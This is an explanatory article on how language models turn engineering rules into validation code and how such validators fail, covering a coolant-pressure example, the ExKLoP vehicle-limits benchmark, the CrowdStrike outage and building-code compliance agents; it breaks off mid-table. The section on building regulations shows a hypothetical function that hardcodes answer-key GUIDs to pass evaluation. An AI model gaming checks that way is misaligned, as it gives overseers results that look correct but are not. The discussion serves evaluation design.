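# Using language models to turn engineering rules into validation code, and what it takes to trust the result

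## What a validator does and how a language model writes one

Engineers state many of their rules in ordinary language, such as a pressure range in a pump manual, a minimum door clearance in a building code, or a distance between beacons beside a railway track. A *validator* is a program or formal statement that determines whether data, a design or the state of a system satisfies such a rule. People have written validators by hand for decades. As Simpson, Kozak and Doake recount in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Sergot and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program in 1986. Writing a validator by hand requires someone who understands the rule, the data and a programming language. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can produce code as well as prose, could shorten this work. An engineer supplies the rule and a description of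 the data, and the model returns a program that accepts or rejects records.

Such a program can run without an error and still enforce a different rule from the one the engineer meant. Even a short rule such as "Coolant pressure must stay between 1.5 and 2.2 bar while the pump runs" can lead to at least five mistakes of this kind.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Someone has to decide what the rule means before anyone can program it. "Between" may or may not include 1.5 and 2.2 themselves. The pressure could be gauge pressure, measured against the surrounding air, or absolute pressure, which reads about 1 bar higher. Pressure takes a moment to build once the pump starts, so a literal check would fail every start-up unless it allowed a grace period. The check also needs a defined result for when the pump is running and the sensor returns nothing. A model that receives only the sentence has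 to settle each of these points, and the engineer may not notice how it did so. The example here treats 1.5 and 2.2 as passing values, uses gauge pressure, allows no grace period at start-up, and counts a missing reading while the pump runs as a failure.

Górski, Wysocki and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Expert Knowledge into Logical Programs via LLMs*, had models write range checks for vehicle data, with the limits set in advance. The target function returns 1 if every value xᵢ lies in the closed interval [xᵢ,min, xᵢ,max], and 0 otherwise. Some rules are too vague to turn into checks. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026) describes an industrial tool that extracts checkable rules from written requirements and leaves out words such as "strong" or "instantly" unless they refer to something measurable. It would rightly extract no rule from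 "Coolant pressure must be adequate."

A validator can be written as a Python function, which spells out the steps of the check, or as a *declarative check*, which states only what must hold, in a restricted language that a separate engine evaluates. One common engine is an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical constraints. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025) compares the two options on rules about text strings, using five hand-made strings that satisfy each rule and five that break it, and the results favour Python. The paper also reports a drawback of Python, which is that there is no known method for formally proving two Python functions equivalent. With constraints, a solver can look for contradictions between rules, or for a rule that can never apply.

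However, a solver's proof is reliable only if the program was translated correctly for the solver. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) reports faults in its own audit tool for model-written control programs. A mismatch between the tool and the simulated environment made 22 programs appear to break their specifications. Worse, the translator kept stale values for code it could not translate, so the solver "proved" one safety property for 63 programs based on a constant.

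*Binding* links each quantity in the rule to its field, unit and type in the data. Suppose the plant logs one record per second with three fields: `pump_on`, which is never blank; `p1`, the coolant pressure in kilopascals; and `p2`, the oil pressure in kilopascals. One bar is 100 kilopascals. Neither `p1` nor kilopascals appears in the rule, so the model has to get this information elsewhere, usually from a description of the data.

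Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026), in *Metadata-Driven AI*, show what such a description can and cannot do. Their example is an analysis of 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting wildlife, but the binding problem is the same. The model receives about 4 kilobytes on the table's 14 columns (names, types, ranges, sample values) and no rows. It returns a short program that names the two columns it depends on, and the user keeps the program for next year's file. A check on the names stops the run if someone has since renamed a column, but the program runs anyway if costs are now in thousands of dollars. The coolant rule has the same weakness. A plant that swaps its sensor for one reporting in bar may well keep the field name `p1`, and the validator would then start rejecting good records.

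With meaning, language and binding settled, the model writes the code. Górski and colleagues gave their models an instruction, some example functions and the rules, then put each result through three checks. Does Python parse it? Does it run on test data without crashing? Do its verdicts match the labels? After a failure, the error message went back to the model for another attempt, up to ten times. A correct function for the coolant rule is short:

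```python
def coolant_ok(rec):
    if not rec["pump_on"]:
        return True              # the rule applies only while the pump runs
    if rec["p1"] is None:
        return False             # no reading, so no evidence of compliance
    bar = rec["p1"] / 100        # p1 holds kilopascals
    return 1.5 <= bar <= 2.2
```

The last step is to run the validator over the records and report the results. A useful report gives the record, the value, the limit and the source of the rule, not just "fail". The system that Simpson and colleagues describe tags each rule with a reference to the clause of law it comes from.

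### Writing the check once, or judging every record

Once the function exists, it can check records without the model. In another common arrangement, the model receives the rule with each record and decides whether the record complies.

Cost is the obvious difference. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) screened 4,500 start-up founders for venture capital. Judging each founder against each rule would have taken one model call per pair. Instead, a single call produced 30 candidate rules as Python code, which then ran on every founder. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied business workflows and was written partly by a company in that field. It found that generating code once became cheaper than calling the model each time after about 17 transactions. If that figure carried over, a log with one record per second would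 reach the break-even point within the first minute.

Being able to review the code matters more. An engineer can read `coolant_ok`, notice the `/ 100`, and ask a colleague whether `p1` really holds kilopascals. If it doesn't, she changes one line and reruns the check on the whole log. A judging model can generate an explanation for each verdict, but no fixed text determines the next one.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0, the setting at which it always picks its most probable next word. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending one prompt to a model 1,000 times at this setting and getting 80 different texts. The cause was server load, which changes how the hardware groups its arithmetic. The texts were short biographies that matched for their first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a one-word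 verdict may well vary less. Modified low-level code made all 1,000 texts identical, but the model ran more slowly.

Variation caused by a change of model is harder to eliminate. Simpson and colleagues tested models as judges of nested eligibility rules in March and April 2026, using the same prompts and model names both times. On one set of 68 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 61 correct to 67, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60, which could be noise. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-5.3 by the second test, so nobody could repeat its result.

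Their company, Aethis, makes the alternative, in which a model writes the rules and a solver-based engine runs them. Its reported 100% score doesn't measure how well models write rules, because the benchmark took the engine's own rule set as correct, and no language model had written that rule set. Accuracy is also not a safe argument against using models to judge cases directly, since by April three of them had also scored 100% on the insurance cases. The argument for writing the check once rests on review and repetition. But because the engine guarantees only execution, as Simpson and colleagues concede, a wrongly written rule gives the same wrong verdict every time.

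All this works only if the data are already in fields. For scanned invoices, which have no such fields, Trooskens and colleagues fixed the workflow in code but still called a model to read each document. In *Code-as-Auditor*, Kim (2026) similarly turns privacy regulations into checklists and decision trees, then has a model answer questions about the evidence in each case. An engineer can review the code in these hybrids in advance, but not the model's answers.

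### Five functions that run and are wrong

A reviewer needs to know what to look for. Python runs each of these without an error:

```python
def wrong_unit(rec):             # kilopascals read as bar
    if not rec["pump_on"]: return True
    if rec["p1"] is None: return False
    return 1.5 <= rec["p1"] <= 2.2

def strict_limits(rec):          # < where the rule needs <=
    if not rec["pump_on"]: return True
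    if rec["p1"] is None: return False
    return 1.5 < rec["p1"] / 100 < 2.2

def pump_ignored(rec):           # pump condition dropped
    if rec["p1"] is None: return False
    return 1.5 <= rec["p1"] / 100 <= 2.2

def missing_passes(rec):         # missing value treated as a pass
    if not rec["pump_on"]: return True
    if rec["p1"] is None: return True
    return 1.5 <= rec["p1"] / 100 <= 2.2

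def wrong_field(rec):            # oil pressure in place of coolant
    if not rec["pump_on"]: return True
    if rec["p2"] is None: return False
    return 1.5 <= rec["p2"] / 100 <= 2.2
```

A validator commits a *false accept* when it passes something the rule forbids, and a *false reject* when it refuses something the rule allows. Six records bring out both:

| Pump | p1 (kPa) | p2 (kPa) | Correct verdict | `wrong_unit` | `strict_limits` | `pump_ignored` | `missing_passes` | `wrong_field` |
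|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 185 | 310 | accept | false reject | accept | accept | accept | false reject |
| on | 220 | 310 | accept | false reject | false reject | accept | accept | false reject |
| on | 260 | 205 | reject | reject | reject | reject | reject | false accept |
| on | 2 | 310 | reject | false accept | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| off | 0 | 0 | accept | accept | accept | false reject | accept | accept |
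| on | none | 310 | reject | reject | reject | reject | false accept | reject |

Testing one ordinary reading (185) and one that is plainly too high (260) will expose `wrong_unit` and `wrong_field` but not the other three. `strict_limits` gives a wrong result only when the reading is exactly at the limit, `pump_ignored` only when the pump is off, and `missing_passes` only when a value is blank.

The errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. `wrong_unit` rejects every healthy record while the pump runs, so somebody will notice within minutes, but its one false accept is a coolant line at 0.02 bar, about the worst state the plant could be in. `missing_passes` is harder to notice because it makes a plant with a dead sensor look healthy until somebody checks.

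### Counting the errors

To score a validator, testers compare its output with *reference verdicts*, the pass or fail answers they take as correct. Suppose a log holds 10,000 records, of which 20 are invalid, and a validator catches 95% of the invalid records and wrongly rejects 1% of the valid ones. It finds 19 invalid records, misses 1, and wrongly rejects about 100 of the 9,980 valid records.

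*Recall* is the share of invalid records that the validator catches, here 19/20, or 95%. *Precision* is the share of its rejections that are justified: 19/(19 + 100), or about 16%. Whoever works through the rejections will find roughly five good records for every bad one. *F1* combines the two in a single figure that stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.16 × 0.95 / (0.16 + 0.95) ≈ 0.27

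Accuracy alone would not show any of this. The validator gives the right verdict on 99% of records, but a function that accepted every record would be right on 99.8%.

F1 can mislead as well. The 0.27 measures how well the validator finds invalid records. Measured on finding valid records, the same validator, with the same 101 mistakes, has an F1 above 0.99. Precision also depends on the proportion of invalid records in the data. On a test set with equal numbers of valid and invalid records, a common design, this validator's precision would be 99%, so users would not expect the 16% they would get in service.

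The two error rates avoid that problem because each has its own denominator. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, describe a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, a model long since superseded, judged plans for rearranging blocks. It accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans, a false-accept rate of 84%, and rejected 1 of 55 valid ones, a false-reject rate of 2%. Its overall score of 61 correct out of 100 doesn't show that almost all the errors were false accepts.

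The outage of July 19, 2024 showed the damage one false accept can do, though no language model was involved. The security company CrowdStrike regularly sends detection patterns written by its engineers to a sensor program that runs deep inside Windows. Ordinary software called the Content Validator checks the patterns before release. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of one type of pattern listed 21 inputs while the sensor supplied 20, and the validator relied on the definition. This binding error stayed hidden because earlier patterns and the automated tests all had a wildcard in field 21, so none of them needed the missing value. When a new pattern did need it, the validator accepted the pattern, the sensor tried to read a 21st input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. The sensor also did not check the length of its input list,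 and the company did not stage the release. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" as one reason for deploying the update. Safety standards require evidence to justify this kind of trust, under the name of tool qualification. The faulty update was live for 78 minutes and affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

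## Vehicle operating limits written as Python checks

Górski and colleagues built a benchmark, ExKLoP, from rules about as simple as the coolant rule, which has one sensor and two limits. They measured how often language models turned these rules into correct Python. The better models wrote correct code for more than nine in ten prompts, and several improved further after being shown their errors. However, each rule was tested at only three or four points, so a mistake like the one in `strict_limits` could pass every test.

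### The rules and the prompts

The rules cover 17 parameters of a truck's working day, such as distance, engine speed, axle load and fuel. Another is compaction cycles, so it is probably a refuse truck. In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, Górski and colleagues list the limits, which include 20 to 110 km a day, 550 to 1,600 engine revolutions per minute, and 2,000 to 8,000 kg on the first axle.

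Each rule comes in five wordings that are not quite equivalent. "In a typical day, a vehicle travels between 20 and 110 km" leaves open whether exactly 20 km passes. Another version calls it "rare" to cover less than 20 km or more than 110, which makes 20 km acceptable but also implies that a truck could cover 15 km on a quiet day without breaking the rule. The benchmark treats 15 km as out of range under every wording.

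In the first task, range checking, each prompt contains 2 to 12 such rules, and the model must write code that returns 1 only if every value is within its limits.

Ranges alone let some impossible days through. Five hours of driving, five of idling and five with the power take-off engaged (the shaft through which the engine drives the truck's machinery) are each within limits, and so is a total of ten hours. The three don't fit into ten hours, however, and a separate rule says that their sum may not exceed the total. The second task, constraint validation, covers relations of this kind. With R as the set of related pairs and Oᵢⱼ as a comparison such as ≤ or ≥, the function is:

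F(x₁, …, xₙ) = 1 if xᵢ Oᵢⱼ xⱼ for every pair (i, j) in R, and 0 otherwise.

Górski and colleagues give the example of a rule that the first axle may not carry more than the second, which becomes x₁ ≤ x₂. The dataset also includes the sum rule, which doesn't fit the formula because it compares one parameter with the sum of three others.

There are 50 prompts for each number of rules, which makes 550 prompts for ranges and 400 for relations, where each prompt has 2 to 9 relations. All 950 draw on 130 rule sentences, which Górski and colleagues call premises. These sentences probably express 17 ranges and nine relations in five wordings each, since 26 × 5 = 130. Because the prompts reuse the same sentences, a statistical bound that treated them as 950 independent trials would be too narrow.

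The example functions in each prompt have placeholders where the parameter names and units would be.

### Test points and scores

To test a range, Górski and colleagues pick four values: one below the lower limit, two inside the range and one above the upper limit. They keep all other parameters at a nominal value, an ordinary value that passes. A prompt with twelve ranges therefore needs 48 test records. Testing every combination of the four values across all twelve ranges would take 4¹² records, or almost 17 million.

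Tests of a relation use three values, two that satisfy it and one that breaks it. If the second axle carries a nominal 7,500 kg, the test values for the first axle could be 3,000, 6,000 and 8,000 kg, and only 8,000 kg would break the rule.

The benchmark has two scores, both measured over prompts:

- Formalization Success Rate (FSR) = X_f / X
- Logical Consistency Rate (LCR) = X_c / X

Here X is the number of prompts, X_f the number for which the model returned Python without syntax errors, and X_c the number for which the code also ran and gave the right verdicts. LCR is a strict score because, under this definition, one wrong verdict out of 48 excludes the prompt from X_c. It does not separate false accepts from false rejects, so a reader can't tell from an LCR of 0.90 whether the model tends to accept bad records or reject good ones.

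### Results by model

The seven models have open weights and date from 2024 or early 2025. They are small by current standards, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights (the "B" in their names means billion). The table gives the LCR of each model's first answer and of its code after the last useful round of repair. A dash means that Górski and colleagues did not repair that model's code.

| Model | Ranges, first | Ranges, repaired | Rounds | Relations, first | Relations, repaired | Rounds |
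|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 1.00 | – | – | 0.96 | – | – |
| Codestral-22B | 0.87 | 0.98 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.97 | – | – | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.92 | – | – | 0.78 | 0.95 | 2 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.95 | – | – | 0.82 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.87 | 0.91 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.45 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 6 |

The table omits FSR because it is 1.00 almost everywhere and never below 0.99. The smallest model wrote valid Python for almost every relation prompt, but its code was correct for only about 8 of the 400. Repair raised that to about 76. With repair, Codestral, a model specialized in code, went from about 352 correct prompts to about 396.

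Crashes were the most common problem, especially on relations. They happened because functions had the wrong number of arguments or used variables that the code never defined. Some functions also left out a parameter. A crash is obvious on the first run, but a function that omits a limit accepts every record that breaks it.

Górski and colleagues also report reversed comparisons, and their example is odd. They count "X2 <= X1 instead of X1 >= X2" as an error, but the two expressions mean the same thing, and no test could tell them apart. It may be a misprint for X1 <= X2. Another possibility is that the model swapped the arguments and left the comparison alone:

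```python
def pto_ok(total, pto):          # total hours first, then power take-off hours
    return pto <= total

def pto_swapped(pto, total):     # same comparison, other argument order
    return pto <= total
```

If the test program passes the total first, `pto_swapped` assigns ten hours of operation to `pto` and two hours of power take-off to `total`, so it rejects a normal day. A reviewer who looks only at the comparison would miss this binding error.

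### Longer prompts often went better

On ranges, scores rose with the number of rules in the prompt, even for the weak models. On relations, Gemma3 and the two smallest Qwen models did worse on prompts with more rules, while the other models again did better. The increases are surprising because each added rule is another chance for error. A model that got each rule right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would get everything right in 94% of two-rule prompts but only 69% of twelve-rule prompts.

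Górski and colleagues suggest that the additional parameters helped the models reason. Another possible explanation is that the prompts contained as many example functions as rules, so a model with twelve ranges to write also saw twelve examples. Separating the two effects would require a run that keeps the number of examples fixed. The examples can't fully explain the results either, because the first version of the benchmark used the same arrangement, and two of its six models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, got worse on ranges as the prompts grew.

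### What the repair rounds add

Each repair prompt included the failed code and the error message, and no model used more than six of the ten rounds allowed. The errors came from running the code on the test points, and Górski and colleagues don't describe a separate set of points for the final score, so the repaired scores appear to measure agreement with the same points that guided the repair. Codestral's 0.99 is weaker evidence of how its code would perform on new records than Llama3-70B's 0.96, which came from a first answer.

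Such a score can overstate how many programs are correct. Adnan and Kuhn (2026) ran a similar loop in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, using four Qwen2.5 models on 175 programming problems with both visible and hidden tests. After repair, 51.7% of the programs passed the visible tests, but only 31.1% passed the hidden ones too. These algorithmic problems are much harder than a range check, so the gap in ExKLoP is probably a good deal smaller. Researchers could easily measure it by holding out some of the points, as work on building regulations does with whole building models.

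It is also unclear how much the error messages themselves help, because each repair round is another try, which can succeed by luck. In the second version of the study, the first answers were generated at temperature 0 and the repairs at 0.6, which lets the model vary its output. Llama3-8B was tested in both versions and started at 0.82 on relations each time. It reached 0.83 in the first version, where repairs ran at temperature 0, and 0.90 in the second. The second version also allowed more rounds, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of how much temperature matters, but Górski and colleagues credit part of the improvement to the extra variety.

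The missing control is to ask again without any feedback. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran it on 378 short Python tasks, allowing up to eight retries, with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, including the two smallest models in ExKLoP. The 1.5B model's success rate rose from 57% to 75% when it got the original prompt again, but only to 69% when it got real test output or was told only that its program was wrong. The 3B model reached 78% with the repeated prompt and 74% with test output, and at 7B the difference was too small to be meaningful. Verma's explanation is that a model that sees its failed program tends to copy it. Between 33% and 68% of such retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of retries from the original prompt alone.

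*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) reports somewhat better results for error messages. It tested models of 0.5B to 1.5B parameters on 290 cases that eight earlier attempts had failed to solve, and a solution also had to pass tests that never appeared in the prompt. Showing the model its failed code solved 18 fewer cases than asking afresh. Adding the facts from the failed test made up the difference, and both methods then solved 26. The facts therefore helped mainly by offsetting the harm done by showing the code.

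The evidence for repair is stronger for larger models. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Repair raised every model's pass rate, by 5 to 30 percentage points, with most of the gain in the first two rounds. In a cost comparison, repair also did better relative to fresh attempts as models became more capable. The error messages may therefore have contributed more to Codestral's improvement than to the 1.5B model's. For the 1.5B model, Verma's result suggests that asking again would have worked at least as well.

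Repair is also much better at removing crashes than wrong answers. Arimbur's models fixed about 77% of failures from undefined names but only about 45% of wrong answers. In an extreme case from the first version of ExKLoP, by Górski and colleagues, Qwen2-7B's score on ranges rose from 0.37 to 0.77 when it fixed its crashes, then to 0.78 when it worked on its logic. (The abstract of that version gives the gain from repair as 3% at most, which is true only for the relations.) In Adnan and Kuhn's experiment, wrong answers made up between 79% and 100% of the failures that remained after five repairs, depending on the benchmark. An engineer can therefore expect a validator from such a loop to run, but any remaining fault is likely to be in its verdicts.

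### Faults the test points can miss

The two inside points of a range could be the limits themselves. The definition allows this without requiring it, and Górski and colleagues do not mention placing any point on a limit. If the points lie elsewhere, a strict comparison goes unnoticed. Take the distance rule, 20 to 110 km, with four points that fit the definition:

```python
points = [(10, False), (50, True), (80, True), (130, False)]

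def correct(d):  return 20 <= d <= 110
def strict(d):   return 20 < d < 110
def too_wide(d): return 15 <= d <= 125

for f in (correct, strict, too_wide):
    print(f.__name__, all(f(d) == label for d, label in points))

# correct True
# strict True
# too_wide True
```

All three functions pass every test. `too_wide` is the worse problem in practice, because its limits are wrong and it accepts a day of 120 km. A function could pass these tests with any lower limit above 10 km and up to 50 km. Replacing the four values with 19, 20, 110 and 111 would expose both faults without adding any tests. Tests of relations between values need boundary cases too. Testing a first axle at 3,000, 6,000 and 8,000 kg against a second axle at 7,500 kg doesn't check whether the function accepts equal loads, which the rule allows.

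Changing one parameter at a time leaves another gap. Both functions below reject every single value that is out of range, as long as everything else is normal:

```python
def toggles(rec, limits):
    ok = True
    for name, (low, high) in limits.items():
        if not low <= rec[name] <= high:
            ok = not ok              # should be: ok = False
    return ok

def moving_only(rec):
    if not 0 <= rec["speed"] <= 80: return False
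    if rec["speed"] > 0 and not 550 <= rec["rpm"] <= 1600: return False
    return True
```

`toggles` reverses its result at each violation, so two violations cancel out. It rejects a truck at 120 km/h or an engine at 3,000 rpm, but accepts a truck with both violations. A competent model would rarely write this. `moving_only` is a more plausible mistake, since a model could easily write code that applies the engine limit only when the truck is moving. It accepts a parked truck with its engine at 3,000 rpm. The test would catch that only if the nominal speed were 0.

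Testing parameters in pairs would catch both faults. Twelve parameters form 66 pairs, and 16 combinations per pair make 1,056 records, which Python can check almost instantly. The inside points would have to include the limits, because `moving_only` fails at a speed of exactly 0. To find out how many other faults a set of points misses, a tester can plant faults in copies, called mutants, of a correct function.

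Some mistakes can't show up in ExKLoP because neither formula has a condition such as "while the pump runs", a missing value or a unit conversion. Three of the five faulty coolant functions therefore have no counterpart in it. High scores on this benchmark are good evidence that a model can copy limits into comparisons and combine them, but weak evidence of how it would handle a plant log with a field called `p1`.

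### Newer models

In February 2026, the first author's page in the dblp computer science bibliography, *Franciszek Górski*, still listed ExKLoP only as a preprint, and nobody appears to have published a run with 2026 models. Such a run might not be very informative, because Llama3-70B already scored 1.00 on ranges with a single answer. Current models are far stronger, so most would probably score close to the maximum on both tasks. A rerun would benefit more from harder test points than from newer models.

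*Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026) tested two 2026 models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, on a related task with more complicated rules. The models had to decide whether each of 100 database states was legal, given the database's structure, the code that enforces its rules and the tables those rules use. Both often rejected legal states along with illegal ones. In one variant, the model could write and run its own database queries. The queries often covered relevant data, but the checks were incomplete or wrong. One error concerned which previous status a record should have at the start, and the queries caught none of 17 cases that required checking how a value had changed.

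Checks compiled directly from the same rules scored 1.00. The compiler could produce them because the rules already existed as code and tables. If an engineer has only a sentence from a manual, a person or a program still has to translate it.

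## Building regulations written as reusable checking functions

Building regulations are written in prose, and the data they apply to are much less tidy than a log with three fields. Architects now describe a building in a *building information model*, a 3D model in which each door, wall or stair is an object with properties such as width and material. Design programs exchange these models in the Industry Foundation Classes (IFC) format, an ISO standard. An IFC file gives each object a type, a shape, a globally unique identifier (GUID) and links to other objects, such as the wall that holds a door. Two programs that follow the standard can still store the same dimension under different names, or one can leave it out because it can be calculated from the shape. A validator therefore has to find the relevant values in each new building's model before it can compare them with a limit.

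In *Assessing the Viability of LLM Agents for Generating Reusable Compliance Checking Functions*, Fuchs, Hellin and Borrmann (2026) tested whether a language model can write functions that still work on a different building. They used 16 rules and 12 buildings, four of which they kept for the final test. On those buildings, four of the 16 functions were perfect and six scored zero.

### An agent with an answer key

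The model, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, worked as an agent, so it could run code and act on the results. For each rule, it received the wording, the limits and the correct answers for four training buildings, including the GUID of every object that breaks the rule. It had to write a Python function that takes an IFC file and returns a list of the GUIDs of objects that break the rule. Any object not on the list passes.

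The agent had up to 15 rounds. It might print all the properties of a staircase in one round, then run a draft function in the next and compare the output with the correct list. When the agent submitted a function, the system ran it on all the training buildings and sent it back if it crashed.

The system then ran the function on four validation buildings. A second agent read the code, the logs and the error counts, chose a likely cause (overfitting, say, or an ordinary bug) and wrote a hint for the next attempt. Fuchs and colleagues instructed this second agent not to pass on the validation answers, because a model that has the answers doesn't need to check anything:

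```python
def doors_on_wrong_floor(ifc_path):
    if "duplex" in ifc_path:
        return ["GUID of door 7", "GUID of door 8"]
    return []
```

This function is perfect on the duplex and useless everywhere else. A hint without GUIDs makes that kind of cheating much harder.

After at most two retries, the system kept the best version and ran it on the four test buildings. Only these buildings were fully held out, because the validation results had already influenced the hints and the choice of version. Each function took between 4 and 57 minutes to produce.

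### Scores on unseen buildings

Fuchs and colleagues sorted their rules with a classification that Wawan Solihin and Charles Eastman published in 2015. Class 1 rules need only values given explicitly in the file, such as the thickness of a slab. Class 2 rules require the function to derive a simple value or relate several objects, for example to check that a door is on the same floor as its wall. Class 3 rules require helper shapes that the file doesn't contain, such as the clear area in front of a door.

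For each rule, they added up the correct rejections, false rejects and false accepts across the four buildings in a set and calculated one F1 score from the totals. The table shows the average of these scores over the rules.

| Class | Rules | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| All | 16 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

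They also report an average per-building score of 0.59 on the test set. This overstates performance, because a building with no violations scores 1.0 whenever the function returns an empty list.

The training score is surprisingly low for an agent that had the answers. On three of the class 3 rules, the function didn't correctly identify any violations, even in training. These results at least suggest that the agent wasn't copying GUIDs into its code.

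Most of the fall from 0.55 to 0.40 comes from two rules, slab thickness and uniform stair dimensions, which both went from 1.00 to zero. The test buildings contained no violations of the stair rule, so its zero means only that the function wrongly rejected something in one building. For the 11 rules with violations in all three sets, the average was 0.50 in training and 0.49 on test, though some individual rules scored much higher on test and others much lower. Twelve buildings are too few for a stable average, as Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge, so the individual failures are more useful for understanding what goes wrong.

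### Slab thickness and riser height

The slab rule allows a thickness of 0.30 to 1.0 m. In the training set, the function found all 14 slabs that broke this rule and rejected no valid ones. It missed all three violations in the test set, which were in the same building, because of a binding error. The thickness was recorded under the label "Dicke", which is German for thickness.

All three errors are false accepts. Fuchs and colleagues don't print the function, but one like this would fail in the same way:

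```python
def bad_slabs(slabs):
    bad = []
    for s in slabs:
        t = s.get("Thickness")      # None if the file uses another name
        if t is not None and not 0.30 <= t <= 1.0:
            bad.append(s["guid"])
    return bad

print(bad_slabs([{"guid": "A", "Thickness": 0.20}]))   # ['A']
print(bad_slabs([{"guid": "A", "Dicke": 0.20}]))       # []
```

It is `missing_passes` from the coolant example again, except that here the value exists and the function looks in the wrong place.

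Validation couldn't catch the problem because none of the four validation buildings had a slab that broke the rule, so a function that always returned an empty list would have scored 1.00. The function for another rule, which requires at least 1,220 mm between two doors in series, was worse. It had found none of the eight violations in training, but it scored 1.00 on validation because those buildings had no violations of that rule either. That score is apparently why the agent never got a retry, and the function went on to score zero on the test set.

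Four of the 16 rules had no violations in the validation buildings. Excluding those rules lowers the average validation score from 0.54 to 0.39, so the close match between training and validation in the table is partly due to which buildings happened to be available. Adding a violation to one validation building would have revealed the error in the two-door function, but it would have revealed the error in the slab function only if that building also used an unexpected label.

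A more dependable remedy for the slabs is to stop treating a missing value as a pass. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that can give each object one of five verdicts: pass, fail, not applicable, an alert for incomplete model data, or a request for a manual check. There, a slab with no readable thickness would get an alert, and somebody would quickly find "Dicke".

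An authority can also prescribe the property names in an Information Delivery Specification file and have software check each building model for them. Fuchs and colleagues point out that this moves the work to whoever prepares the model.

The function for riser height, the height of one step, made the opposite error. The rule allows 100 to 180 mm. On the test buildings, the function found all three violations, but its precision was only 0.30, so it also rejected about seven objects that complied. An architect going through the results would notice these false rejects sooner than the missing slabs.

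Fuchs and colleagues trace them to contradictory properties. In their example, the standard IFC property for riser height is 0.55 m, while a maximum riser height from Revit, Autodesk's design program, is 0.18 m. A function rejects the stair if it reads the first value and accepts it if it reads the second, which is exactly at the limit. The paper doesn't explain the 0.55 m value, which is far too high for an ordinary stair. But 0.55 feet is 168 mm, a normal riser height, so the export may have written feet into a field for metres. If so, the error is in the file, and a function would catch it only by comparing the property with the stair's actual shape, or at least with a plausible range of riser heights.

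Slab thickness and riser height are class 1 rules, supposedly the easiest, but that holds only if the file records the number clearly. Several class 2 rules did better because they depend on links between objects, which the test files stored in the same way as the training files. The functions for doors and their walls, for stairs and the slabs they connect to, and for the floor levels of rooms on one storey were all perfect on the test set.

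Links can also be missing. Another class 2 rule requires at least two doors in any space of 50 m² or more, and the function for it found only 4 of the 25 violations. It relied on IFC records of what borders each space, which are incomplete or absent in some files. The 21 misses are false accepts, so the function probably skipped rooms without records. If it had counted them as having no doors, it would have rejected them.

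### The turning circle and other geometry

One class 3 rule did transfer, the requirement that a wheelchair turning space be at least 1,525 mm across. To check this, the function has to find the largest circle that fits inside the floor outline. It found both violations in the test buildings and rejected nothing else. Fuchs and colleagues explain that fitting a circle into a polygon requires no assumptions about how someone modelled the building.

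That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the function's earlier results well. In training, the function rejected five objects, only two of which were violations. On the validation buildings, it caught 1 of 22 violations and wrongly accepted the other 21. The perfect test score is based on two objects, and the function had just failed on four other buildings it had not been written for.

For most of the class 3 rules, and some in class 2, the agent replaced the real geometry with something simpler, which can lead a function to accept a room that breaks the rule. Suppose both arms of an L-shaped lobby measure 3 m along the outer wall and are 1.2 m wide. The largest circle that fits is at the bend and is 1.41 m across, so the lobby fails the rule. A function that uses the bounding box (the smallest rectangle around the lobby) gets 3.0 m, and one that uses the convex hull (the outline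 a rubber band would make around the shape) gets 2.46 m, so both accept the lobby. In a rectangular room, all three methods give the same answer, so a training set with only rectangular rooms could never expose these errors.

Fuchs and colleagues traced the failures on seven rules to shortcuts of this kind, including bounding boxes, convex hulls and randomly placed points. The worst results came from rules about space that must stay free. The function for clearance in front of doors scored zero on all three sets, although the agent used 2.4 million tokens on it, more than on any other rule. The agent also couldn't view the shapes it constructed, so it couldn't see that a clearance zone was on the wrong side of a door.

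Alnuzha and Bloch (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs for Adaptive Design Review*, found a similar divide with a different model and program. Their Revit add-in lets a designer type a rule, and a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro writes a check for it in C#. If the code doesn't compile, the model gets the compiler's error messages and tries again, up to three attempts in total. The designer then looks at the results and decides whether to store the check for later projects.

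They requested four new checks five times each and compared the results with values they had read from the building models themselves.

| Rule | Correct runs |
|---|---|
| Beam span is less than 20 times its depth | 5 of 5 |
| Doors are at least 32 inches wide | 5 of 5 |
| Bathroom doors open outward | 3 of 5 |
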